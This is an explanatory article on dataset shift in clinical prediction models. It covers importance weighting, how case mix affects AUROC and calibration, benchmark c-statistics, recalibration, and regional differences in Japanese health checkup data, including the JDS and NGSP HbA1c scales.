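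One compromise is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no weighting and 1 means full weighting. With λ = 0.5, the weights in the example become 0.5 and 2, the two groups count equally, and the effective sample size is 640. This removes part of the bias and adds less noise than full weighting. Shimodaira notes that the best weight for a moderate sample lies between the two extremes.

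If a developer tunes a simple model by ordinary cross-validation, the chosen λ may suit the source hospital better than the hospital where the model will be used. Ordinary cross-validation repeatedly holds back part of the training data and tests the model on it, so it judges the model on the source's mix of cases. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) compared this method with one that also weights the held-back records. They fitted straight lines to 150 noisy points from a curve and tested them near the edge of the training range. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with the weighted version.

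Full weighting can also do worse than no weighting on real data. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, predicted the birth weight of American babies from facts about the mother and the pregnancy. They trained linear models on 50 to 200 births from 2016 and tested them on births from 2024, so the shift was in time rather than place. Full weighting did worse than none at every sample size, though the gap had nearly closed by 200 births. An average of models with different values of λ did best. Most clinical models are trained on far more than 200 records, so the result matters mainly for small datasets. In the paper's simulations, stronger weighting was more useful when outcomes were less noisy.

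### Age shifts in simulated and real data

Dockès and colleagues simulated a disease that becomes more common with age. Each person has two features that drift with age, and the features of sick people are slightly offset from those of the healthy. The target population is older than the source. The researchers trained two support vector machines, which classify people by drawing a boundary between the sick and the healthy. One could draw only a straight boundary, and the other could draw a curved one.

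The curved boundary still worked well in the older population. The straight boundary fitted the younger population reasonably well but did badly in the older one. Giving more weight to older people in the training data improved the straight boundary.

Some researchers instead "regress out" age by predicting each feature from age and keeping only the residual, the part that age does not explain. This made both classifiers perform poorly in both populations, even the one that supplied the training data. In the simulation, older people have different features and more disease, so the features predict disease partly because they reflect age, and the residuals no longer contain that information.

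The idea comes from research on causes, where age may be a confounder. A confounder affects both a treatment and an outcome, which creates a misleading association between them. Researchers have to account for that association to learn whether a drug works, but they can use it if they only want to predict who is ill. Dockès and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, regressing out the hospital often makes predictions worse.

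They found the same pattern in real data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, when predicting whether a person smoked. They drew a young sample, with 90% from the youngest fifth of participants and 10% from the oldest fifth, and an old sample with the proportions reversed. Gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, beat a linear classifier in every combination of training and test sample. When the training and test samples differed in age, weighting helped the linear classifier but hurt gradient boosting. Regressing out age made every result worse.

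This was a true covariate shift, because the researchers selected people by age alone and age was among the features. Even so, gradient boosting did worse on older people when trained on the young sample than when trained on the old one. The likely reason is that only about 9,000 of the 90,000 people in the young training set came from the oldest fifth.

### A linear model that fails on sepsis

A 2026 tutorial, *Covariate shift*, simulates a shift using real records of intensive-care patients from PhysioNet, a public archive of medical data. Its code draws two groups from the same dataset according to how long each patient was in hospital before entering intensive care. Most of the 15,000 patients in the source group entered after a delay, while most of the 8,000 in the target group entered almost at once.

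| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, linear model | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| AUROC, non-linear model | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Observed sepsis rate | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Average predicted risk, linear model | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Average predicted risk, non-linear model | 4.0% | 4.3% |

The linear model did no better than chance in the target group. Sepsis was fairly common after long delays and less common after shorter ones, but it rose sharply among patients who went straight to intensive care, probably because they were already the sickest. A linear model can't fit both the fall and the rise, so this one followed the general decline and gave its lowest risks to the direct admissions, who were at high risk. The non-linear model, another form of gradient boosting, had learned the rise from the few direct admissions in its training data.

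The tutorial slightly overstates the result when it says that the non-linear model does not degrade at all. The drop of 0.02 in AUROC is within the variation between runs, but the model's average prediction was somewhat low. Both models were also poor at predicting sepsis to begin with. The more useful lesson is that a developer who saw only the source column might well have chosen the linear model for its simplicity, because the two AUROCs there differ by only 0.01 and both models predict the right average risk.

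Simple models are less prone to overfitting, but under covariate shift their simplicity can cause them to fail. Dockès and colleagues list the common belief that simpler models transfer better to new settings as a misconception about dataset shift.

### Does weighting help flexible models?

The theory suggests leaving a flexible model unweighted, since it should be close to correctly specified. Ge and colleagues think many large modern models are close to correctly specified. But a flexible model trained on little data has to smooth over details it could learn from more data, so it may behave like a simpler model.

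Bargagli-Stoffi, Landry and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning*, compared weighted and unweighted versions of Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that sums many small decision trees and limits each one's influence. They simulated 200 source records and 150 target records with four features, repeating each test 40 times. When half or a quarter of the source records came from the target's distribution, the unweighted model had the lower average error. When none did, the weighted model was better, though both models had larger errors than in the other cases. So weighting helped only when the source had few people like those at the target. The simulation used one invented outcome function and a small source sample, so it would be unwise to infer a general threshold from it.

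They also applied the method to real data from Belgian schools. Students in Flanders had taken a financial literacy test but students in Wallonia had not, so the researchers used the Flemish results to predict the missing scores. Maths scores and family wealth differed between the regions, but weighting barely changed the quality of the predictions. The researchers concluded that the unweighted model was probably robust enough.

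Importance weights may have no effect on some very large models. Ge and colleagues cite a 2022 result about linear models with more parameters than training records. Once such a model fits every training record exactly, it ends up the same with or without weights, because the error on every patient is already zero. A small project, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found something similar in a neural network, which separated two classes perfectly however the loss was weighted. Its test of covariate shift, on images, was inconclusive.

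Covariate shift can still harm a flexible model. Ge and colleagues also describe results for kernel methods, which fit smooth curves without a fixed formula. For these, plain unweighted fitting can do worse than the best possible method. A well-chosen penalty on complexity fixes this if the weights have an upper limit. If they have no limit, the known solution is to weight the records but cap the largest weights.

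Overall, the evidence supports starting with a flexible, unweighted model and comparing it with a weighted one. Weighting is most justified when a hospital wants a simple model that staff can inspect. But most of these tests use simulations or data from outside hospitals. The results from moving models between intensive-care units, discussed later, are a tougher test.

### Estimating the weights

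In practice nobody knows p(x) or q(x). Estimating each density separately is very hard with dozens of features, but the weights require only the ratio. The most common approach is to train a classifier to guess which site a record came from. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, describe the procedure for clinical models:

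1. Pool the features from both sites and estimate each record's probability of coming from the source.
2. Turn that probability into the odds that the record came from the target rather than the source.
3. Fit the prediction model to the source records, with those odds as weights.

In the earlier example, suppose the target also supplies 1,000 records, of which 800 are high-risk. Of the high-risk records in the pool, 800 come from the target and 200 from the source, so the odds are 4, which is the correct weight. If the target supplies only 500 records, the odds are 400:200, or 2, for high-risk patients and 100:800, or 0.125, for low-risk ones, which are half the correct weights. Halving every weight doesn't change which parameters maximise the weighted likelihood, so the two hospitals need not supply equal numbers of records.

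The classifier's probabilities have to be well calibrated, because the weights come directly from them. It doesn't need to tell the sites apart well, and it couldn't do better than chance if their patients were identical.

Other methods estimate the ratio directly by adjusting the weights until the weighted source records resemble the target records, for example by matching the averages of the features. Zhang and colleagues used one of these methods, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, which chooses the weights that minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target distribution and the weighted source distribution.

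All these methods need features from both sites, but not outcomes from the target site. This helps a hospital that has plenty of records but would have to wait years to learn who gets ill. The methods are less practical for a company that sells one finished model to hundreds of hospitals, since each hospital would need its own weights and refitted model. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability of clinical prediction models* (2024) found that researchers had made little use of this kind of weighting in clinical prediction.

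The choice of features used to compute the weights also matters. A classifier that sees an irrelevant feature such as postcode will use it to tell two regions apart, which produces extreme weights that add noise without removing any bias. Dockès and colleagues advise leaving such variables out. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a similar theoretical argument. Under certain conditions, weights based on a suitable summary of the features lead to a lower expected error at the target than weights based on all of them, once the sample is large enough.

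### When covariate shift is harmless, and how this fails in a clinic

A model's predicted risks stay accurate when the patient population changes if P(Y|X) is the same at the source and target sites, the source has patients like those at the target, and the model is flexible enough and has enough data to be accurate for those patients. Each of these conditions can fail in ordinary clinical work.

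If P(Y|X) differs, weighting on the features can't repair the model. At hospital C in the fever example, the weights would be 1.1 for patients with a fever and 0.975 for everyone else. After weighting, the model would still predict risks of 30% and 5%, when the true risks there are 40% and 8%. Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues point out that researchers can't verify in practice that P(Y|X) is the same. Until a hospital has outcomes of its own, it can only judge whether this is plausible.

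Overlap, which statisticians also call positivity, means that any kind of patient who appears at the target could also have appeared at the source. It fails completely when a heart failure model trained only on men is used for women. The weight for women's records would be their frequency at the target divided by zero, and the source has no such records to weight. Dockès and colleagues give a less obvious example from a 2017 competition to predict lung cancer from chest scans. The people in the dataset were smokers who had not recently had illnesses such as pneumonia. In an ordinary hospital, the winning program would encounter other lung diseases that were missing from its training data, and it could mistake them for cancer. The source can include a wider range of patients than the target without violating overlap.

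Even where the sites overlap, a model can be inaccurate for the target's patients because its formula is too rigid, as with the linear sepsis model, or because it was trained on too few of them. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 50,000 admissions, of which 50 are patients on dialysis, and a kidney unit then adopts it. For the kidney unit, the effective size of the training set is closer to 50 than to 50,000. Even a flexible model can't learn much about risk in dialysis patients from 50 of them. Weighting would make those 50 records dominate the fit, so the best remedy is probably to collect more.

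If none of these problems occurs, each patient's predicted risk at the new site is about right. The model's AUROC may still fall, for example because the patients there are more alike and so harder to rank.

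## Why can measured accuracy change when the predicted risks are still correct?

The AUROC measures how well a model ranks a particular set of patients, so it depends on those patients as well as the model. Suppose a model sorts people into two groups and predicts a risk of 5% for one and 40% for the other. These are the true risks at the source hospital, where 800 of the 1,000 patients are in the low-risk group. A referral hospital has the same true risks but the opposite mix, with 800 high-risk patients. A third hospital has the same mix as the source, but a new drug there has halved the high-risk group's true risk to 20%.

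| | Source | Referral hospital | New-drug hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk group: with / without the outcome | 40 / 760 | 10 / 190 | 40 / 760 |
| High-risk group: with / without the outcome | 80 / 120 | 320 / 480 | 40 / 160 |
| Cases the model predicts | 120 | 330 | 120 |
| Cases that occur | 120 | 330 | 80 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The AUROC again comes from pairing patients who had the outcome with patients who did not, but many of these pairs are now ties, which count as ½. The source has 120 × 880 = 105,600 pairs. In 80 × 760 of them the patient with the outcome ranks higher, and 40,000 are ties. The three results are:

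- Source: (80 × 760 + ½ × 40,000) / 105,600 = 0.77
- Referral hospital: (320 × 190 + ½ × 155,500) / 221,100 = 0.63
- New-drug hospital: (40 × 760 + ½ × 36,800) / 73,600 = 0.66

At the referral hospital, 70% of the pairs are ties because most patients, with or without the outcome, come from the same group. The model therefore ranks patients poorly, even though every risk it predicts is correct. At the new-drug hospital, it predicts 120 cases but only 80 occur. Judged by AUROC alone, the referral hospital would appear to have the worse problem.

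### When discrimination moves and when calibration moves

Which measure changes also depends on whether the prediction is causal or anti-causal. The AUROC, which measures discrimination, depends on P(X|Y), while calibration, which compares predictions with how often the outcome follows, depends on P(Y|X). Van Amsterdam defines a shift in case mix as a change in how common the cause is. When a model predicts an effect from its causes, this shift usually changes discrimination but not calibration. When a model infers a cause from its effects, calibration usually changes instead, and discrimination stays the same.

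Two theorems make this precise. The theorem about calibration assumes that P(Y|X) is the same at both sites and that the sites overlap. Write f(x) for the model's prediction and define its error for patients with features x as

ξ(x) = |f(x) − P(Y=1|X=x)|.

The calibration error at a site is the average of ξ(x) over its patients. If ξ(x) is zero for every kind of patient at the source, it is also zero for every kind at the target, so the target's calibration error is zero whatever its mix of patients.

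The theorem about discrimination assumes that P(X|Y) is the same at both sites and that each site has people with and without the outcome. Sensitivity and specificity are then the same at both sites for every threshold, and so is the AUROC. This holds even if the model's predicted risks are badly wrong.

The condition on ξ(x) is stricter than the usual definition of calibration, which requires that, among the people to whom a model gives a 20% risk, 20% have the outcome. Suppose half of those people have diabetes and a true risk of 30%, and the other half have a true risk of 10%. The hospital records diabetes, but the model ignores it. A calibration plot looks perfect because it groups patients by predicted risk, and the average true risk in this group is 20%. At a target where 80% of the people with this prediction have diabetes, the average is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%. The model's prediction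 is now six percentage points too low on average, although the risk for a person with given features hasn't changed. The theorem doesn't cover this model because its prediction was already wrong by ten points for everyone in the group.

All real models have this problem to some degree. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) tested three kinds of survival model on patients from several hospitals. Calibration got worse when the hospitals differed in how prognostic factors related to outcomes, as we would expect from the theorem. It also got worse when they differed in the distribution of those factors. So the claim that calibration holds when case mix changes is true of an ideal model and a useful approximation for a good one.

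Van Amsterdam's simulation of a diagnostic model shows the opposite case in the framework, where the AUROC stays the same but the predicted risks become wrong. A test result averages 0 in people without a disease and 1 in people with it, and varies equally in both groups. The AUROC is about 0.76 wherever doctors use the test. But the disease affects 20% of people in a screening programme and 50% in a hospital. A result of 0.5 is equally likely with or without the disease, so a patient with that result has a risk equal to the local prevalence. A model trained on the screening programme would predict a risk of 20% for a hospital patient with that result, when the true risk is 50%.

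### How well the framework fits published models

Van Amsterdam's test on cardiovascular models, mentioned earlier, used the relative change in AUROC:

δ = (AUROC at validation − AUROC at development) / (AUROC at development − 0.5).

A fall from 0.80 to 0.65 gives δ = −0.5, which means the model has lost half of its advantage over chance. If diagnostic models were purely anti-causal and samples were very large, δ would be zero for all of them. The variance for prognostic models is 8.2 times that for diagnostic models (95% interval 3.41 to 15.10).

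That interval comfortably excludes 1, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. The 16 diagnostic validations cover only 11 models, so some share a model and are not independent. Prognostic studies may also vary more for other reasons, such as differences in length of follow-up. The source review had no quantitative measures of calibration, so van Amsterdam could not test the prediction that matters more to a doctor who quotes a risk to a patient, that calibration is steadier for prognostic models.

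Van Amsterdam acknowledges that the theory may be unrealistic in assuming that a shift changes only the features or only the outcome. He also notes that a shift in something the model leaves out can spoil calibration. Reviews of diagnostic models find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, which researchers call the spectrum effect. The disease may be more advanced where it is more common, as with the thrombosis rule that did worse in primary care. P(X|Y) then differs between sites, and the theorem about discrimination no longer applies.

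Individual prognostic models can also show the diagnostic pattern. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* tested a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. The AUROC was 0.708 in the development cohort and 0.718 at an outside site, but the odds of inflammation among patients there were about a third of what the model predicted. The outside sample had 100 patients, and the interval for its AUROC ran from 0.576 to 0.831, so discrimination may have changed undetected. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the overprediction. The sites probably differed in some factor that the model did not include.

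From this framework, van Amsterdam concludes that if discrimination and calibration both stay stable across several sites, this proves that the sites were not meaningfully different. Stability in both measures is then weaker evidence of robustness than stability in one while the other changes. The general point is good, because a model tested only on similar patients has not had a hard test. But "proves" is too strong, since a footnote in the same paper describes a shift in case mix that raises the AUROC among some patients and lowers it among others, so that the two effects cancel.

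### Benchmark values for the AUROC

*Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (Van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a single model's AUROC varies so much between validations that nobody can predict it in a new setting with much certainty. Epidemiologists therefore needed a way to tell whether a particular fall in AUROC came from the patients or from the model.

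Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed comparing the observed figure with benchmark values. The more useful benchmark is the model-based c-statistic, "c-statistic" being another name for the AUROC. It is the AUROC that the model would get at the new site if all its predictions there were correct. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, explain how to calculate it:

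1. Use the model to predict a risk for every patient at the new site.
2. Draw a simulated outcome for each patient from that risk, so that someone with a predicted risk of 40% has the outcome in about 40% of draws.
3. Calculate the AUROC from the simulated outcomes, and average it over at least 100 repetitions.

The gap between the development AUROC and this benchmark reflects case mix, and any gap between the benchmark and the AUROC observed at the new site reflects errors in the model. In the two-group example, the benchmark for the referral hospital is 0.63, the same as the observed AUROC, so case mix explains the whole drop. The new-drug hospital has the same patients and predictions as the source, so its benchmark is 0.77. Its observed AUROC is 0.66, and the whole drop comes from wrong predictions.

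The other benchmark is a model refitted to the new site's patients using the same features. If the refitted model ranks patients much better, the original gave the features the wrong relative weights. This check would miss the fault at the new-drug hospital, because a refitted model would predict 5% and 20%, which keeps the two groups in the same order and leaves the AUROC at 0.66.

A model's predicted risks can also be wrong when its AUROC is unchanged. Nieboer and colleagues simulated a model with one feature, whose true effect on the log-odds was 3 per unit at the source and 2 per unit at the target. The feature also varied 1.5 times as widely among the target's patients. The weaker effect and wider spread cancelled out, so the AUROC was 0.92 at both sites. But the model gave a patient one unit above average a risk of 95% when the true risk was 88%. The model-based benchmark, which is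 the AUROC expected at the target if the predicted risks were correct, was 0.96, so the observed 0.92 revealed the error. A competing test, which checks only whether the AUROC has changed by more than chance, flagged at most 3% of these simulated datasets, but up to 39% of datasets in which the patients were more alike and the model was correct.

Nieboer and colleagues then took a model of death within six months of a brain injury, which had an AUROC of 0.71 in the trial that produced it, and applied it to 14 other datasets. The results ranged from 0.64 to 0.85. Three of them illustrate how the benchmark changes the reading:

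| Dataset | Benchmark if the model were correct | Observed AUROC | Refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| HIT II | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| APOE | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

SLIN and HIT II have almost the same observed AUROC. In SLIN, the patients were more alike than in the original trial, and the model did about as well as a correct model could. In HIT II, the patients were more varied, so a correct model would have improved to 0.77. In APOE, the model did far better than it would have if its predicted risks had been correct. The features evidently separated survivors from other patients more sharply there than the model assumed, so its high predicted risks were probably too low and its low ones too high.

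The benchmark can match the observed AUROC even when the predicted risks are wrong. Suppose the model in the two-group example gave everyone at the source half the correct odds, so that it predicted 2.6% and 25% instead of 5% and 40%. The benchmark and the observed AUROC would both be 0.77. Researchers therefore still have to check calibration.

*Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to 158 validations of 104 models on data from clinical trials. Where the original AUROC was available, the median fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and about half of this fall came from a narrower case mix rather than model failure. When the trial's patients closely resembled the population used to develop the model, the fall was smaller and case mix explained about two-thirds of it. Trials tend to admit a narrow range of patients,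 so case mix probably matters more here than it would between two ordinary hospitals.

*Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, by De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, later presented another way to separate the two influences. A later section covers formal methods for dividing a change in performance among its sources.

### The membership model

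A benchmark shows how much a difference in case mix affected the AUROC. To measure how different the patients are, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) fit a "membership model" in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*. This logistic regression predicts whether each person came from the development sample or the validation sample. It resembles the site classifier that researchers use to estimate importance weights, but it includes the outcome as well as the features. If the membership model's AUROC is near 0.5, the two samples are hard to tell apart, and the validation tests little more than whether the result is reproducible, even if the patients live in another country.

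Debray and colleagues also compare the model's linear predictor, the weighted sum of the features, between the samples. If its values are more spread out in the new sample, the AUROC should rise. Its average shows whether the new patients' predicted risk is higher or lower overall.

They illustrate this with a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis from seven patient characteristics and D-dimer, a blood test for clot fragments. They developed it on 1,295 primary-care patients and tested it on three other samples, the last from secondary care. Two figures, both on the log-odds scale, describe its calibration. Calibration-in-the-large should be 0, and a negative value means the predicted risks are too high on average. The calibration slope should be 1, and a value below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

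| | Development | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a thrombosis | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| AUROC of the membership model | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| AUROC of the thrombosis model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration-in-the-large | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

Sample 1 is almost indistinguishable from the development sample, yet the model's predictions there were clearly too high. The true odds were about 0.59 times the predicted odds (e^−0.52 = 0.59). Sample 2 is the easiest to distinguish from the development sample, but its average predicted risk was almost exactly right. Three samples are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a difference in patients is a separate problem from an error in predicted risks.

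Sample 3 has the highest AUROC but the worst calibration-in-the-large, so a hospital that judged the model by discrimination alone would have thought it performed well. Only 52% of the sample's patients had an abnormal D-dimer, compared with 69% in the development sample, but thrombosis was just as common. Debray and colleagues suspect that the model lacks an important predictor.

### What recalibration repairs

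Once a hospital has outcomes for its own patients, it can adjust the predictions without building a new model. The usual formula is

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk),

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The simplest version changes only the intercept a, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, as a pure prevalence shift requires. Changing the slope b as well pulls extreme predictions towards the middle or pushes them further apart, which helps with a model that was overfitted. As long as b is positive, neither change alters the order of the patients, so the AUROC stays where it was.

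Updating only the intercept is the wrong correction for the new-drug hospital, where the model predicts risks of 5% and 40% but the true risks are 5% and 20%. To match the total of 80 observed cases, the update has to multiply everyone's odds by about 0.585, which changes the predictions to 3% and 28%. The average prediction is then correct, but the low-risk group's prediction, which used to be right, is too low, and the high-risk group's is still too high. Updating the slope as well, to 0.61, gives the correct 5% and 20%.

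Two numbers can fix this model because it has only two groups. When the effects of several features have changed by different amounts, the hospital has to re-estimate some coefficients or add new features, which requires data from many more patients. Debray and colleagues regard the need for this revision as a sign that the model transports poorly.

But simple recalibration is often enough. *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* applied an American model for predicting high blood pressure, from the Framingham study, to people in the Norwegian HUNT study. The model ranked people by risk about as well as newly developed local models did, but it overestimated their risks. At some thresholds, using it to make decisions would have been worse than ignoring it. After recalibration, it was well calibrated and nearly as useful as the best of the new models.

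Gulati and colleagues also compared decisions based on each model with two simple policies, treating everyone and treating no one, at thresholds from half the average risk to twice the average. Of the models, 91% did worse than the better of the two policies at one or more of these thresholds. Updating the models made this much less likely, and they recommend doing it before widespread clinical use.

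### The case against recalibrating by reflex

In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to recalibrating a model without first asking why it is miscalibrated. They imagine that hospital A has built a model to predict whether cancer will return after surgery. The model is miscalibrated at hospital B because pathologists there assess tumours differently, so hospital B recalibrates it. If hospital B's way of assessing tumours is unusual, the recalibrated model will be worse than the original for most other hospitals. If hospital B is about to adopt hospital A's methods, the recalibrated model will soon be worse even at hospital B.

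They also give the real example of a model of prostate cancer risk. Its developers used data from a screening trial in which every participant was asked about family history. In ordinary clinical records, doctors may note a relative's cancer only if it was aggressive or occurred at a young age, so a recorded family history indicates a higher risk in those records. Knowing this helps every hospital that uses clinical records, whereas re-estimating the intercept at one hospital helps only that hospital. Validating a sepsis model separately at each of the roughly 5,000 American hospitals with an intensive-care unit would be impractical, since many of these units have fewer than five beds.

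A difference in outcome prevalence between hospitals does not explain miscalibration, though researchers often say it does. In the two-group example, 12% of patients at the source hospital and 33% at the referral hospital have the outcome, yet the predicted risks are correct at both. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports coronary aneurysms in 2.4% of children with Kawasaki disease at one Chinese site and 9.7% at another. It attributes the miscalibration to this difference and updates the intercept. That may well have been the right correction, but a fourfold gap could come from sicker children, different treatment or a different way of measuring arteries, and an intercept update suits some of these better than others.

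Swaminathan and colleagues make a similar mistake in explaining why a model of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) from a community study underestimated the risk in stroke patients at an academic hospital. They attribute this to the patients' higher underlying risk, but a good model gives higher risks to higher-risk patients. Its predictions will be too low only if some of the extra risk comes from something the model doesn't include, such as the stroke itself, or if it handles its own features badly in such patients.

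They are not against recalibration in general, and they concede that finding the cause takes expertise and data that a hospital may lack. Sometimes the cause is predictable. Van Amsterdam expects that a model with anti-causal features will probably need recalibrating at every new site where calibration matters, because the disease will be more or less common there. A hospital whose model is giving patients wrong risks can't always wait for an explanation, so it seems reasonable to recalibrate in the meantime, as long as the hospital keeps the original model and compares the two again whenever its tests, definitions or treatments change.

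## Why do health checkup data differ from one region to another?

Health checkups repeat the same tests every year on people who are mostly well, so researchers can use the data to predict who will develop a disease. Hospital records describe people who came in because something was wrong, and their doctors choose tests according to what they suspect. Checkups give nearly everyone the same tests, which removes doctors' choice of tests as a cause of dataset shift, but other causes remain.

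Since 2008, Japan's public health insurers have offered an annual Specific Health Checkup to everyone aged 40 to 74. As Watanabe and Noguchi (2025) explain in *Beyond Average Effects*, staff measure body mass index, waist and blood pressure, test blood and urine, and ask about habits and medication. The aim is to find people at risk of metabolic syndrome, a combination of abdominal obesity with high blood pressure, blood sugar or blood fats. To train a model of disease onset, researchers usually take people without the disease at one checkup and find out whether they have it later.

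Research checkups cover fewer people in more detail. The Iwaki Health Promotion Project has held one every year since 2005 in the Iwaki district of Hirosaki, a city in northern Japan's Aomori Prefecture. It collects about 3,000 items on each person, according to *Reduction in medical costs for cardiovascular diseases through innovative health awareness projects*. Some participants respond to advertisements, and others come on a public health nurse's recommendation. In 2018, 1,056 people took part. *Association of sedentary behaviour and physical activity with cardiometabolic health* puts the number of adults invited at about 10,000, but *Association of the COVID-19 pandemic with changes in objectively measured sedentary behaviour* puts it at about 6,000. Attendance was therefore between 10% and 18%, so most of the district's adults are missing from the data.

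### Who attends

The national checkup reaches far more people. In fiscal 2024, 31.6 million of the 51.4 million eligible people (61.5%) attended, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *2024年度特定健康診査・特定保健指導の実施状況について*. Attendance depends heavily on a person's insurer. The law requires employers to provide annual checkups for their employees. Self-employed people, retirees and people without work are mostly insured through their municipality, and for them the checkup is voluntary.

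| Insurer | Everyone aged 40–74 | Men 40–44 | Men 70–74 | Women 40–44 | Women 70–74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipalities | 38.8% | 19.8% | 45.0% | 25.8% | 48.2% |
| Japan Health Insurance Association (mainly smaller firms) | 60.6% | 67.9% | 50.9% | 55.8% | 39.3% |
| Health insurance societies (mainly large firms) | 83.8% | 94.0% | 70.6% | 74.2% | 52.1% |

Attendance rises with age in municipal insurance and falls with age in the other two types of insurance. A municipal dataset has few men in their early forties, and they chose to come, while a large company's dataset has nearly all of its men that age. Attendance was also higher in small municipal plans, at 44.7% in those with fewer than 5,000 eligible people and 30.4% in those with at least 100,000. Osaka City's *令和６年度特定健康診査・特定保健指導実施状況について* (2025) reports attendance of 25.8%. A researcher who compares a rural town's municipal checkups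 with a city company's may therefore mistake a difference in insurance for a difference between regions.

Past attendance is the best predictor of whether someone will attend a health checkup. Oyama and Noguchi (2025), in *Development of a machine learning model to predict the probability of health*, studied 58,863 people with municipal insurance in Kochi Prefecture who had attended at least once in five years. About 80% of those who had attended the year before came again, compared with about 20% of those who had not attended for four years or more. Their model predicted 2018 attendance with an AUROC of 0.82 for both men and women. In 2020, during the pandemic, the AUROC was still about 0.80, but the model overestimated attendance.

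People with worse results were less likely to return for another checkup. In 2018, 53% of those whose risk factors had qualified them for the most intensive health advice attended, compared with 70% of those who needed no advice. People with higher blood pressure also attended less. Oyama and Noguchi suggest that some were already seeing a doctor and others wanted to avoid being lectured. The study included only people who had attended before, so it provides no evidence about people who never go.

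Attendance, like other kinds of selection, biases predictions more when it depends on the outcome as well as on the recorded features. Suppose that 1,000 people have the same checkup results, and 100 of them develop diabetes within a year. If 80% of those who stay well return for the next checkup but only 60% of those with diabetes do, the data will show 60 cases among 780 people, a risk of 7.7%. In a region where both groups return at the same rate, the data would show the true risk of 10%. A model trained in one region would then predict the wrong risks in the other, even though the true risk is the same in both.

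Some influences on attendance don't appear in checkup records. Watanabe and Noguchi studied a northern city of about 35,000 people, where about 30% of the municipally insured people in their sample attended. They estimate that when attendance among a person's neighbours rises by one percentage point, that person's chance of attending rises by about 0.13 percentage points. This could bias a model if neighbourhood is related to disease in ways the recorded features don't capture, which it may be, since income and diet often vary between neighbourhoods.

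Following people from year to year is also difficult because their insurer usually changes when they change jobs or retire. Health and Global Policy Institute's *Enhancing Health Checkups for More Effective Early Cardiovascular Disease Detection and Intervention* (2026) describes the gaps this leaves in their records. A company's dataset can therefore lose people around retirement age, when many diseases become more common.

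### Two scales for one blood test

Two regions can also record different numbers for identical blood. HbA1c is the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached to it, which reflects a person's average blood sugar over the past two or three months. Japan began standardising the test in 1993, but its scale, named after the Japan Diabetes Society (JDS), gave results about 0.4 percentage points lower than the scale of the National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program (NGSP), which most other countries used. Kashiwagi, Kasuga and colleagues (2012), in *International clinical harmonization of glycated hemoglobin in Japan*, give the official conversion:

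NGSP (%) = 1.02 × JDS (%) + 0.25.

The diabetes threshold of 6.1% on the JDS scale converts to 1.02 × 6.1 + 0.25 = 6.47%, which rounds to the international threshold of 6.5%. The table shows the effect of misreading a JDS value as an NGSP value.

| JDS value | Correct NGSP value | Correct category | Category if read as NGSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6% | 6.0% | Possible diabetes | High risk of diabetes |
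| 6.1% | 6.5% | Diabetes | Possible diabetes |
| 6.4% | 6.8% | Diabetes | Possible diabetes |
| 6.5% | 6.9% | Diabetes | Diabetes |

Applying the NGSP threshold to JDS values wrongly puts everyone with a value from 6.1% to 6.4% below the diabetes range. Applying the JDS threshold of 6.1% to NGSP values has the opposite effect. For example, an NGSP value of 6.3% would be counted as diabetes even though it is below the NGSP threshold.

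Japan changed HbA1c scales at different times in clinics and in checkups. Under the Japan Diabetes Society's *日常臨床及び特定健診・保健指導におけるHbA1c 国際標準化の基本方針及びHbA1c 表記の運用指針* (2012), clinics switched to NGSP values in April 2012 and showed JDS values beside them for the time being. The Specific Health Checkups reported only JDS values until the end of March 2013, because insurers would have had to alter their software to switch. For that year, a person at the diabetes threshold could get 6.1% from a checkup and 6.5% from a clinic.

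The labels for the two scales were also inconsistent. Some laboratory systems allowed only five characters for a test's name and already used "HbA1c" for the JDS value, so the society told laboratories with those systems to call the NGSP value "A1C". But it told researchers writing in Japanese journals to use "HbA1c" for the NGSP value. Some analysers could not switch to NGSP values, so the PMDA, Japan's regulator of drugs and medical devices, told manufacturers to warn clinics that these machines would still show JDS values. Anyone who combines Japanese checkup data from around 2012 therefore needs to know which scale each record uses, and may not be able to tell from the column name.

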